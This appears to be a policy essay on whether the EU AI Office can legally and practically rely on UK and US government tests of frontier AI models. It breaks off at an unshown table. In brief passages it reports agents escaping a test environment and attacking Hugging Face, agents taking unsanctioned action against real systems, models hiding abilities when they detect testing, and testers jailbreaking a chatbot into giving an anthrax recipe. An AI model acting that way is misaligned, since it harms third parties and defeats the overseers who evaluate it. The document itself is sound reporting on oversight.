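# Can European regulators rely on US and UK government tests of frontier AI models?

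## The European regulator and the American and British testers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the most capable AI models on the European market. American companies make nearly all of those models, and the British and American governments have the most practice in testing them. The Office may therefore have reason to think an American model is dangerous when only foreign governments have examined it, and must then decide how far it can rely on their findings.

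In April 2026, Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. Published accounts of those findings would give a regulator quite different reasons to worry. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, summarised them as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes the simulation that UK AISI used in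 April as an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how many officials it had working on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its own rules. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that the Commission replied with staff numbers. He adds that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, though the offer alone does not show that ENISA has tested the model.

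### Models and evaluations

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies build chatbots, coding tools and autonomous agents on top of it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so it can stop being one when a better model comes out. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate and reduce large-scale risks. Most frontier models will probably fall into this legal category, but only the legal category imposes these duties.

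An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation done before the developer releases the model.

A capability test measures what a model can do, often with its safeguards switched off. UK AISI published one on 1 December 2026. Its researchers had spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated computer network of a fictional company that holds sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that they planted no route into the network, so a model had to find its own. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the results for three models from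 the American developer OpenAI. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over five hours and no human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

In a safeguard test, the testers assume that the model has dangerous knowledge and try to get it out. The New York Times watched four UK AISI specialists ask a chatbot for instructions to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until the chatbot produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The useful result is how much effort the testers needed. A safeguard that experts can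 get past in six hours may still stop most people, though not a determined group with the right skills.

Behaviour tests examine what a model tends to do, including things nobody asked it to do. UK AISI, for instance, studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and act differently as a result. This matters for every other kind of evaluation, since a model that hides an ability during a capability test produces a false result. Capability tests can also reveal behaviour. During the Zero Energy runs, which the institute designed to measure capability, its testers for the first time saw models carry out original, experimental security research on their own.

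A regulator who confuses capability tests with safeguard tests can badly misjudge a model's risk. Zero Energy ran with cyber safeguards disabled, so it supports conclusions about what the Astra models can do, but very few about what European customers could get them to do. A safeguard test doesn't measure capability, so a model that never refuses a request may still be harmless if it lacks dangerous capabilities.

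### One regulator, one agency and two testers

The European Commission created the AI Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February 2024. The Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and is not a separate agency. Its tasks include developing methods to evaluate general-purpose models, conducting evaluations itself and investigating possible breaches of the AI Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's provisions on general-purpose models. It has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

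The Office had 145 staff across six teams in July 2026, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited by Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, presented 38 additional posts as an expansion already under way, but Soares reports that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports enforcement, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises on scientific work that includes testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

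ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is legally separate from the Commission. The EU set it up in 2004, and the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 gave it a permanent mandate. It supplies cybersecurity expertise to EU institutions and member states. It supports DG CONNECT, as Pisonero Hernández reports, but it does not enforce the AI Act against model providers. If ENISA tested a model like Mythos, the AI Office would still have to decide what to do about the result.

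The British and American institutes both date from November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and both were first called AI Safety Institutes. The British one was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the government linked the change to serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

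UK AISI is a research organisation inside the British government. The UK government's July 2026 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, announced the institute's move from the science and technology department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. In a job advertisement, the institute describes itself as the largest government technical team working on AI safety and security, with more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times put its public funding at £360 million, and *Budget Bytes*, an account of the autumn 2026 Budget by the trade association techUK, lists another £120 million. By CEPA's count, the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. It cannot order developers to act on the results, and its researchers do not learn how companies train their models.

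CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the measurement and standards body within the US Department of Commerce. It evaluates models for national security risks under agreements with developers. In May 2026, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what UK AISI receives. According to the same report, the centre recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI, the name on its May agreements, is still more familiar.

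The AI Office is a regulator, while UK AISI and CAISI test models by agreement and have no regulatory role. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared the British and European bodies in March 2025 and found that both had the job of evaluating models and watching for new risks, but that only the AI Office investigated infringements. At that point UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had carried out no technical evaluations. The Commission intends the Office to do some, since *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026) seeks technology specialists whose tasks may include running model and system evaluations.

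The difference in role probably helps explain the difference in experience. A developer that gives UK AISI an unreleased model gets a list of weaknesses to repair, and the institute itself cannot fine it. CEPA says the institute also built trust with the companies by hiring from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. A regulator that can impose fines cannot offer developers quite the same arrangement. But a tester that depends on trust has more reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests than a regulator with legal powers of access does.

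### Three degrees of reliance

"Relying" on a foreign test can mean several things. The weakest form is to treat the result as a warning. For example, an official at the AI Office might read about Zero Energy and write to OpenAI asking what prevents the version sold in Europe from attacking a real company's network. The Office uses the foreign result only to decide where to look, so a mistake by the testers would waste only some correspondence and a few days of work.

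The Office can also use a foreign result as one piece of evidence among others. If it were examining whether a provider's safeguards are good enough, it might consider UK AISI's six-hour break-in alongside the provider's own test reports, complaints from companies that build on the model, and its own staff's findings. The provider would contest the details of the British test, so the Office would need to know which version of the model the testers attacked, what tools they had and what they counted as success.

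The strongest form is substitution, where a foreign result replaces a European test. For example, the AI Office might cancel a planned cyber evaluation of a new model because UK AISI has already run one. An agreement between two authorities to accept each other's tests or inspections without repeating them is called mutual recognition. Thurnherr and colleagues list mutual recognition of results among the ways the AI Office and UK AISI could collaborate, which goes well beyond sharing interpretations. But they also say the two bodies may do better to keep evaluations separate when these need sensitive information or sensitive model access. Pre-deployment tests of frontier models often need such access, so the results that would save the AI Office the most work may also be the hardest to share.

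How far European regulators can rely on a foreign test may depend on whether they use it as a warning, as evidence or as a replacement for their own test. Zero Energy is a good example. Mathur reports that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers had intended, though still no login credentials. The simulated company also had no security staff defending it. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber agency, cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The result can still serve as a warning, but it is weaker as evidence because the models had extra access and faced no defenders. It could hardly replace a European test of whether the model on public sale, with its safeguards working, endangers European companies.

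How far a regulator can rely on a foreign test also depends on whether the test found a danger. One successful attack shows that a model can carry out that attack, at least in those conditions, but a failed attack may only show that the testers did not try hard enough. Evaluators call this effort elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget they use to bring out a model's full ability. UK AISI itself presented the Astra results as a minimum estimate. A regulator who skips a test already knows of any danger that UK AISI's testers found, but may be relying on their elicitation when those testers found none.

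The best reply to this caution is that a second test may be no better than the first. A European team with little practice could elicit less of a model's capability than UK AISI did, and a reassuring result from that team would then give false comfort at public expense. This seems to me a good argument against repeating every test.

 It is a weaker argument for repeating nothing, since a team that never runs a test will not get any better at running them.

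### What a foreign result has to pass

A foreign test result can substitute for the European regulator's own tests only if it is usable in law, visible, relevant, transferable and durable. A result that falls short on several of these can still be useful as a warning.

The AI Office can legally use a result if the AI Act allows it to act on a test that somebody else ran, and if its decision would survive a challenge from the provider. European officials also need to read enough of the result to judge it, and they often cannot. The New York Times reports that UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

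Relevance depends on how closely the risks that the foreign body tests for match those that the EU must address. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes threats to fundamental rights. The New York Times lists UK AISI's priorities as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour, but not threats to fundamental rights.

A result is transferable if it holds for the model that Europeans use. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they build it, and the one a government tests may differ from the one they release. OpenAI made this point about Zero Energy, replying that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

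A regulator can plan around foreign testing only if the testing continues and the findings keep arriving. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that UK AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. CAISI's position looks even less secure. It has no permanent leader, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

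## What EU law requires before the AI Office can act on a foreign test

Suppose UK AISI reports that a model on sale in Europe helps its users break into hospital networks. The AI Office can ask the provider for documents, test the model itself, or demand changes. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, which grant these powers, do not mention tests by foreign governments. The British finding would easily justify asking for documents, but it would count for less in justifying a test by the Office, and least in justifying a demand for changes.

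### Asking for documents

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the technical and safety documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to judge whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines. It doesn't have to cite evidence that something is wrong, so a newspaper article or a British or American test result could prompt one.

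An Article 91 request may also be a practical way to get the foreign result. UK AISI shares its findings with the developer, and the Office could ask the developer for them. According to a critique published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), companies can invoke trade secrets with little proof, and authorities may have to litigate before they see the material. That seems too pessimistic about Article 91, because a developer that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A developer might have a better excuse if its agreement with the British government forbids it to pass the findings on. Article 91 contains no exception for such agreements, but the developer would have to break the agreement to comply with the request.

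The Office first used this power in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent external evaluation and how they monitor models after release.

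Security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models gave the Commission a pressing reason to ask about testing. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests. Both developers briefed the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) recounts an October Euronews report that the AI Office had sent both developers formal requests after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient.

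Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a slightly different account in Lisbon in November. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she describes the earlier requests as general questions about external testing and monitoring. The companies had replied, and the Office was still analysing their answers. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents, asking how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

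### Running an evaluation

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds. It may do so when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a formal alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

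A foreign result could help with either ground. If a provider's documents report that its safeguards held, but UK AISI got past them in six hours, the Office has good reason to call the documents insufficient. The scientific panel could also base an alert on a British or American test, though the words "in particular" mean that the Office need not wait for the panel. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that European companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission about the model's provider. They could attach a UK AISI report to the complaint.

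But a foreign test cannot itself serve as an evaluation under Article 92, which covers only evaluations that the AI Office conducts or that independent experts carry out on the Commission's behalf. A test that UK AISI ran last spring for the British government therefore does not qualify. The Commission might be able to appoint British specialists as its experts, provided that they have the right skills and are independent of AI providers. They would then be carrying out a European evaluation, and the Office would be using their experience without relying on their earlier result.

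A defender of reliance could reply that Article 92 sets no minimum amount of testing, so the Office could take UK AISI's test design, get access to the model and repeat only the most important runs. The Article allows the Office to request access through an API, which lets software send requests to the model, or through other means, including source code. Draft implementing rules described by the law firm CMS would extend this access to the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training, and to the computers that host it. Repeating only some of the runs could work well for confirming a danger, but much less well for confirming a reassuring result.

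### Demanding changes

Article 93 of the EU AI Act contains the clearest limit on foreign evidence. The Commission may ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk when an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". So if the AI Office wants to use this provision to have OpenAI strengthen its filters against cyberattacks, it first needs its own evaluation, which a British report could support but not replace.

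The same Article also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it doesn't mention an evaluation for these measures. Read literally, it would let the Commission request a recall on foreign evidence alone, but not use the same evidence to ask for a better filter. I doubt that the Commission would request a recall on that basis except in an emergency. Any measure must be "necessary and appropriate", and the provider would ask why the Commission had chosen the harshest one without running its own test. But if criminals were already using the model to shut down hospitals, the Commission could reasonably answer that people would die while it waited for test results.

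Foreign evidence could also lead a provider to agree to changes. Before requesting a measure, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which can choose to offer commitments to reduce the risk, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The Commission can then make those commitments binding. A company facing a damaging result from a British test might prefer this to months of European testing.

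### Defending the decision

A provider that disputes a measure has procedural rights, and these rights determine how much of a foreign result the Commission must be able to show. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* states that AI model providers have the same rights that companies have under Article 18 of a 2019 EU regulation on product checks. Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for its decision. The authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond beforehand, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear the company afterwards. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a right to see one's file, subject to legitimate confidentiality. The draft rules that CMS describes include hearings and access to the file in cases that may end in a fine.

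The Commission must also examine the facts itself. The leading judgment, *Technische Universität München* (1991), concerns a Japanese electron microscope that a German university wanted to import free of duty. The Commission refused because its expert group thought a European microscope would serve the same purpose. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusal, partly because the Commission always followed the group's opinion and the group lacked the necessary technical knowledge. UK AISI has that knowledge, but an AI Office that adopted its findings because nobody at the Office could check them would struggle to defend its decision before the same court.

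A foreign result that arrives only as a summary is even weaker evidence. In 2013, the Court ruled for Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because a United Nations committee had linked him to al-Qaeda. The Commission had the committee's summary of reasons, but no evidence to support the allegations that Kadi denied. The Court accepted that security can justify keeping some evidence from the person concerned. It also held that if an authority withholds the evidence from the judges too, they must decide using only the material they have. Sanctions are very different from product regulation, but a provider facing a large fine would surely cite the case.

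By this standard, a detailed public report such as the one on Zero Energy could be part of the evidence for a decision, because it describes the test and the provider can challenge the set-up and the conclusions. A paragraph from the UK government stating that a model poses a serious cyber risk could not carry much weight, however good the unpublished work behind it.

The EU has agreements with both Britain and the United States on exchanging classified information, so the Commission could lawfully receive a classified test report. But it would normally need the consent of the government that wrote the report before showing it to anyone else. If that government refused, the AI Office could use the report to decide what to test, then base its decision on its own results. A refusal matters less when the provider already has the findings, because the provider can hardly claim to be surprised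 by them, but judges reviewing the decision would still need to see the evidence.

### Are the British and American testers "regulatory authorities"?

Article 78 of the Act, as published by Mishcon de Reya, says the Commission may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU, if it first has a confidentiality arrangement with them that guarantees adequate protection. UK AISI could send the Office its findings if British rules allowed it, but for the discussion to be useful, the Office would soon have to send something back, such as the provider's own test results.

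On an ordinary reading, neither tester is a regulatory authority, because neither has powers over developers. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that governments in places that host no frontier developer had also set up almost every evaluation body without power to act on its findings. If only bodies with such power count as regulatory authorities, Article 78(5) leaves the Commission with very few foreign testers to talk to.

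The phrase can arguably be read more loosely, because its purpose is to protect companies' secrets, and a research institute with strict security may protect them better than a badly run regulator. The Commission could also sign an arrangement with the institute's parent department, which may itself be a regulator. The US Commerce Department, for example, regulates exports. But the plain wording would support a provider that objected after its secrets were sent abroad. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, the Office would be safer asking for the provider's consent. Warnings are easier, because Article 78(4) preserves the Commission's existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings across borders.

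### The Code of Practice and outside testers

A foreign government's test is most likely to replace another test under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can sign to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The Code's safety chapter commits them to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation in some cases, for instance when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when they have searched early and found nobody suitable.

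Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to deliberately attack them to find weaknesses, but an accompanying recital allows this testing to be internal or external. The firm commitment to use outside testers comes from the Code, and a provider that hasn't signed it can try to show compliance in some other way. Virkkunen went a little further than the Act when she told reporters in Lisbon that it makes using external experts an obligation.

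Under the Code, external evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. These conditions do not exclude government bodies or bodies outside the EU. A UK AISI cyber test could therefore probably satisfy the commitment for cyber risk, as long as it covered the right model and the institute had enough access. It would not cover the other risks on the Code's list. Providers may also be unable or unwilling to offer such a test for every model. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Anthropic gave UK AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

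Here the British test replaces one that the provider would otherwise have to arrange. The AI Office can accept it as proof that the provider kept its commitment and still run its own evaluation. The Code also helps the Office see the result, because signatories must include available reports from external evaluators in their model report to the Office, as far as confidentiality allows.

### Models that are not on the European market

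UK AISI often tests models before release, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to them at that stage. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, he considers it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service.

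In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replies that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. The Commission also told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers' duties run from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired.

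The dispute is over whether the Act's reach depends on what a company does with a model or on how the model affects Europe. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out to Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market. This favours Scannell, since companies place products on the market deliberately. The Commission can answer that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent attacking Hugging Face was acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not fit that definition well. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, told AFP that the current rules do not cover the testing phase. On the wording alone, Scannell and the lawmakers seem to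 have the better argument about models that never reach Europe.

The disagreement matters less for models that do reach Europe. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that developers must have dealt with safety risks by the time a model reaches the market. Once a model is on sale, the Office can ask what a British pre-release test found and what the provider did about it. Before then, the Office has little to act on even under the Commission's broad reading, because most dangerous findings come from tests that stay contained. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but made an exception for a model that escapes and affects the EU market.

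Government tests can go wrong in this way too. Schwab and colleagues report that UK AISI recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. If one of those agents had damaged a European company, the Commission would have had to decide whether the developer or the British government had lost control of the model.

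## What the US and UK testers publish and share

CAISI and UK AISI share their findings with the developer and with other parts of their own governments. The public learns much less, and CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026. A European official who needs unpublished findings can ask the UK government, the US government or the developer, but has legal power only over the developer.

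### From agreement to findings

Both institutes test unreleased models because developers agree to provide them. The American institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, published by NIST, the standards institute to which CAISI belongs. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, identifies these as the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

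The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its release. Developers often supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. CAISI can also test in classified settings. Developers may use what they learn to improve their models, but the agreements do not require them to.

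A finding can therefore reach many officials in Washington without reaching anyone outside. NIST's announcement does not reproduce the agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may comment on a draft report, delay it or remove trade secrets. This uncertainty matters most when the results are reassuring. If a developer has approved a report describing its model as safe, the AI Office should want to know whether and how the first draft differed.

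In Britain, too, the developer has the most control before testing begins, because it can withhold the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. After the test, it can dispute the findings. OpenAI responded publicly to the Zero Energy results, so a regulator can at least compare the two accounts. If the institute keeps a result private, any disagreement with the developer probably stays private too.

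### CAISI's 40 evaluations

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. NIST did not say how many of the results were public, but only a handful seem to be. The public ones include two reports published jointly with the British institute in late 2024, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and a 2025 report on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The DeepSeek report shows that CAISI can publish detailed results. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them and had no partner's secrets to protect. The AI Office mostly needs results on unreleased American models, and those results are the hardest to publish.

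In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. This account comes from unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who wanted security to play a bigger part in testing. They also told CAISI to take down its May announcement, although NIST had already emailed it to subscribers. European officials would be wise to save copies of any American results they may need.

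CAISI continued testing models for the government. The pause in publication was supposed to last while officials carried out the order, and they finished the testing framework it required by 1 August. But in November, the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing its research.

CAISI's staff have also been reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the agency. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think the arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money. Neither former official is quoted as saying that anyone has changed a result, but the AI Office would still have good reason to ask for the data behind any summary that had passed through a political office.

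### The secret White House framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only consults on the design of the process.

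The order also asked for a voluntary framework through which developers could find out whether a model is covered and give the government access to it. The government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get it before the public does. Government testers may therefore finish with a model well before it goes on sale in America or Europe. Early access is partly meant to help protect critical infrastructure. The order rules out any compulsory licence for releasing a model.

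Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The section on testing does not mention foreign governments. It doesn't forbid officials from sharing a result with the EU, but the AI Office could not cite the section to support a request for one.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework was ready on time. But on 3 August the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *View*, an opinion column. A coalition from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that open-source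 developers had largely been left out of the preview.

The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results, or even say that they took part. So if the AI Office finds no American result for a model, it cannot tell whether the model was tested.

Protect Democracy Project, an American nonprofit, requested records on the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued for them. The government produced 132 pages in September, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In October the government refused to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the nonprofit the month before, according to The Information's *Trump Administration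 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The White House withheld 30 records, totaling 60 pages, from Protect Democracy, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is the seven-page framework itself. Another 28 are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to receive a model early. The government's legal grounds included national security and commercial confidentiality. Protect Democracy was asking about the scheme's rules, and since the government withheld those, it seems unlikely to release the results.

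There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticises the order but accepts that publishing the tests could help adversaries learn which attacks the government can detect. Semafor's columnist adds that the scheme is meant to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. On this view, the tests should not be treated as a safety certificate.

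These arguments justify hiding the test questions, and sometimes the answers. They are much weaker reasons to hide who took part or how an official decides that a model is covered. Hickok points out that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress. Such a summary would also help European regulators, since it could list which models the government had tested, and for what, without describing any attacks.

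Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She proposes having the assessments checked by federally funded research centres, which have security clearance and don't depend on developers for money. This would give the AI Office some assurance that a secret test was done competently. The Office would still have to take the conclusion on trust, which may be enough for a warning but not for a contested decision.

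### What a British report contains

UK AISI's report on Zero Energy is a good example of what the institute publishes. It covers the task, the safeguards, the number of runs and the extra access the models had by mistake. A regulator can use these details to judge how realistic the test was, and a developer can use them to dispute that judgment.

The institute used to publish less. In May 2024, it released results for five models under colour names, without identifying the companies. Officials could use those results to learn what models of the time could do, but not to question a particular provider. The joint reports with the Americans later that year named the models and warned that the findings were preliminary, because the testers had limited time and resources.

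Even a detailed public report usually lacks the full logs, which record each step a model took. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that an agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, which a tester who checks only the booking will miss. In Zero Energy, the logs would show how far the models used their unplanned access, which a count of successful runs cannot show.

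Public reports also tend to give only samples of the prompts, and they rarely include the test environment. A European team could therefore build a test similar to the one in the Zero Energy report, but could not repeat it exactly. If the results differed, both teams would struggle to tell whether the model, the prompts or the simulated network was responsible.

The institute has good reasons to withhold some material. If it published its test questions, developers could train their models on them, which would inflate later scores. Some logs would also be dangerous to publish. When UK AISI's testers got a chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax, the recipe itself was the evidence that they had succeeded. The AI Office should seek a way to read such logs in a secure room rather than have them published.

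UK AISI's software for running evaluations, Inspect, is free and saves a log of each run. European testers can install it, so they should have little trouble opening British logs if the institute and the developer let them.

UK AISI chooses which results to publish, and it has released detailed reports on only some of its tests. If it tends to publish its most striking findings, the models it writes about will look more dangerous than those it leaves out. The AI Office should not assume a model is safe just because UK AISI has published nothing about it.

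### Can the AI Office get the unpublished part?

No public agreement appears to give the AI Office access to either institute's unpublished results. In April 2024, the Office and the American institute committed to a dialogue on subjects such as benchmarks and risks. Later that year, the EU, Britain and the United States helped found an international network of AI safety institutes, which has run joint testing exercises. These contacts can help European staff learn how to test, but they don't require anyone to hand over findings about an unreleased model.

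Freedom of information requests are unlikely to help much. Anyone in the world can ask a British government department for records, but the department can refuse on grounds such as national security or commercial harm, and one of these would probably apply to the most useful material. US law bars intelligence agencies, including the NSA, from releasing records to foreign governments that request them, which would probably include EU institutions.

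The developer is a better source, through either an Article 91 request or its model report under the Code of Practice, but it can pass on only what the testers gave it. Under the American framework, a developer might learn that its model is "covered" without seeing the questions that led to the decision, in which case the Office could not check the decision either.

Classified results would be harder for the Office to obtain. A company that breaks a confidentiality agreement may be sued, but an employee who sends classified American results to the Office without permission may go to prison, and the threat of European fines is unlikely to change that employee's decision. The Office would therefore need the American government's consent, and a developer that withheld the results without it could truthfully say that it had no choice.

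The simplest way for the AI Office to get UK AISI's results might be an agreement between the Office, the institute and the developer. The Office could ask a developer to let UK AISI share its logs and full report, on condition that European staff read them securely and do not pass them on. A developer with a good result has a reason to agree, since it might avoid a second test. One with a bad result has less reason, so the results the Office saw would be skewed towards good ones unless it asked every developer and used Article 91 on those that refused. UK AISI might also hesitate, because developers could become less willing to give it models if they expected its findings to reach a regulator that can fine them.

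### What a regulator needs to audit a result

To audit a foreign result, the AI Office needs enough information to work out what the testers did and whether their conclusion follows. The table shows what the Office could probably get for a British test with a detailed public report and for a CAISI test run since publication stopped in June 2026. "Shared on request" means the Office would have to ask the institute or the developer, and might not get an answer. For a classified test, everything in the CAISI column could be unavailable.

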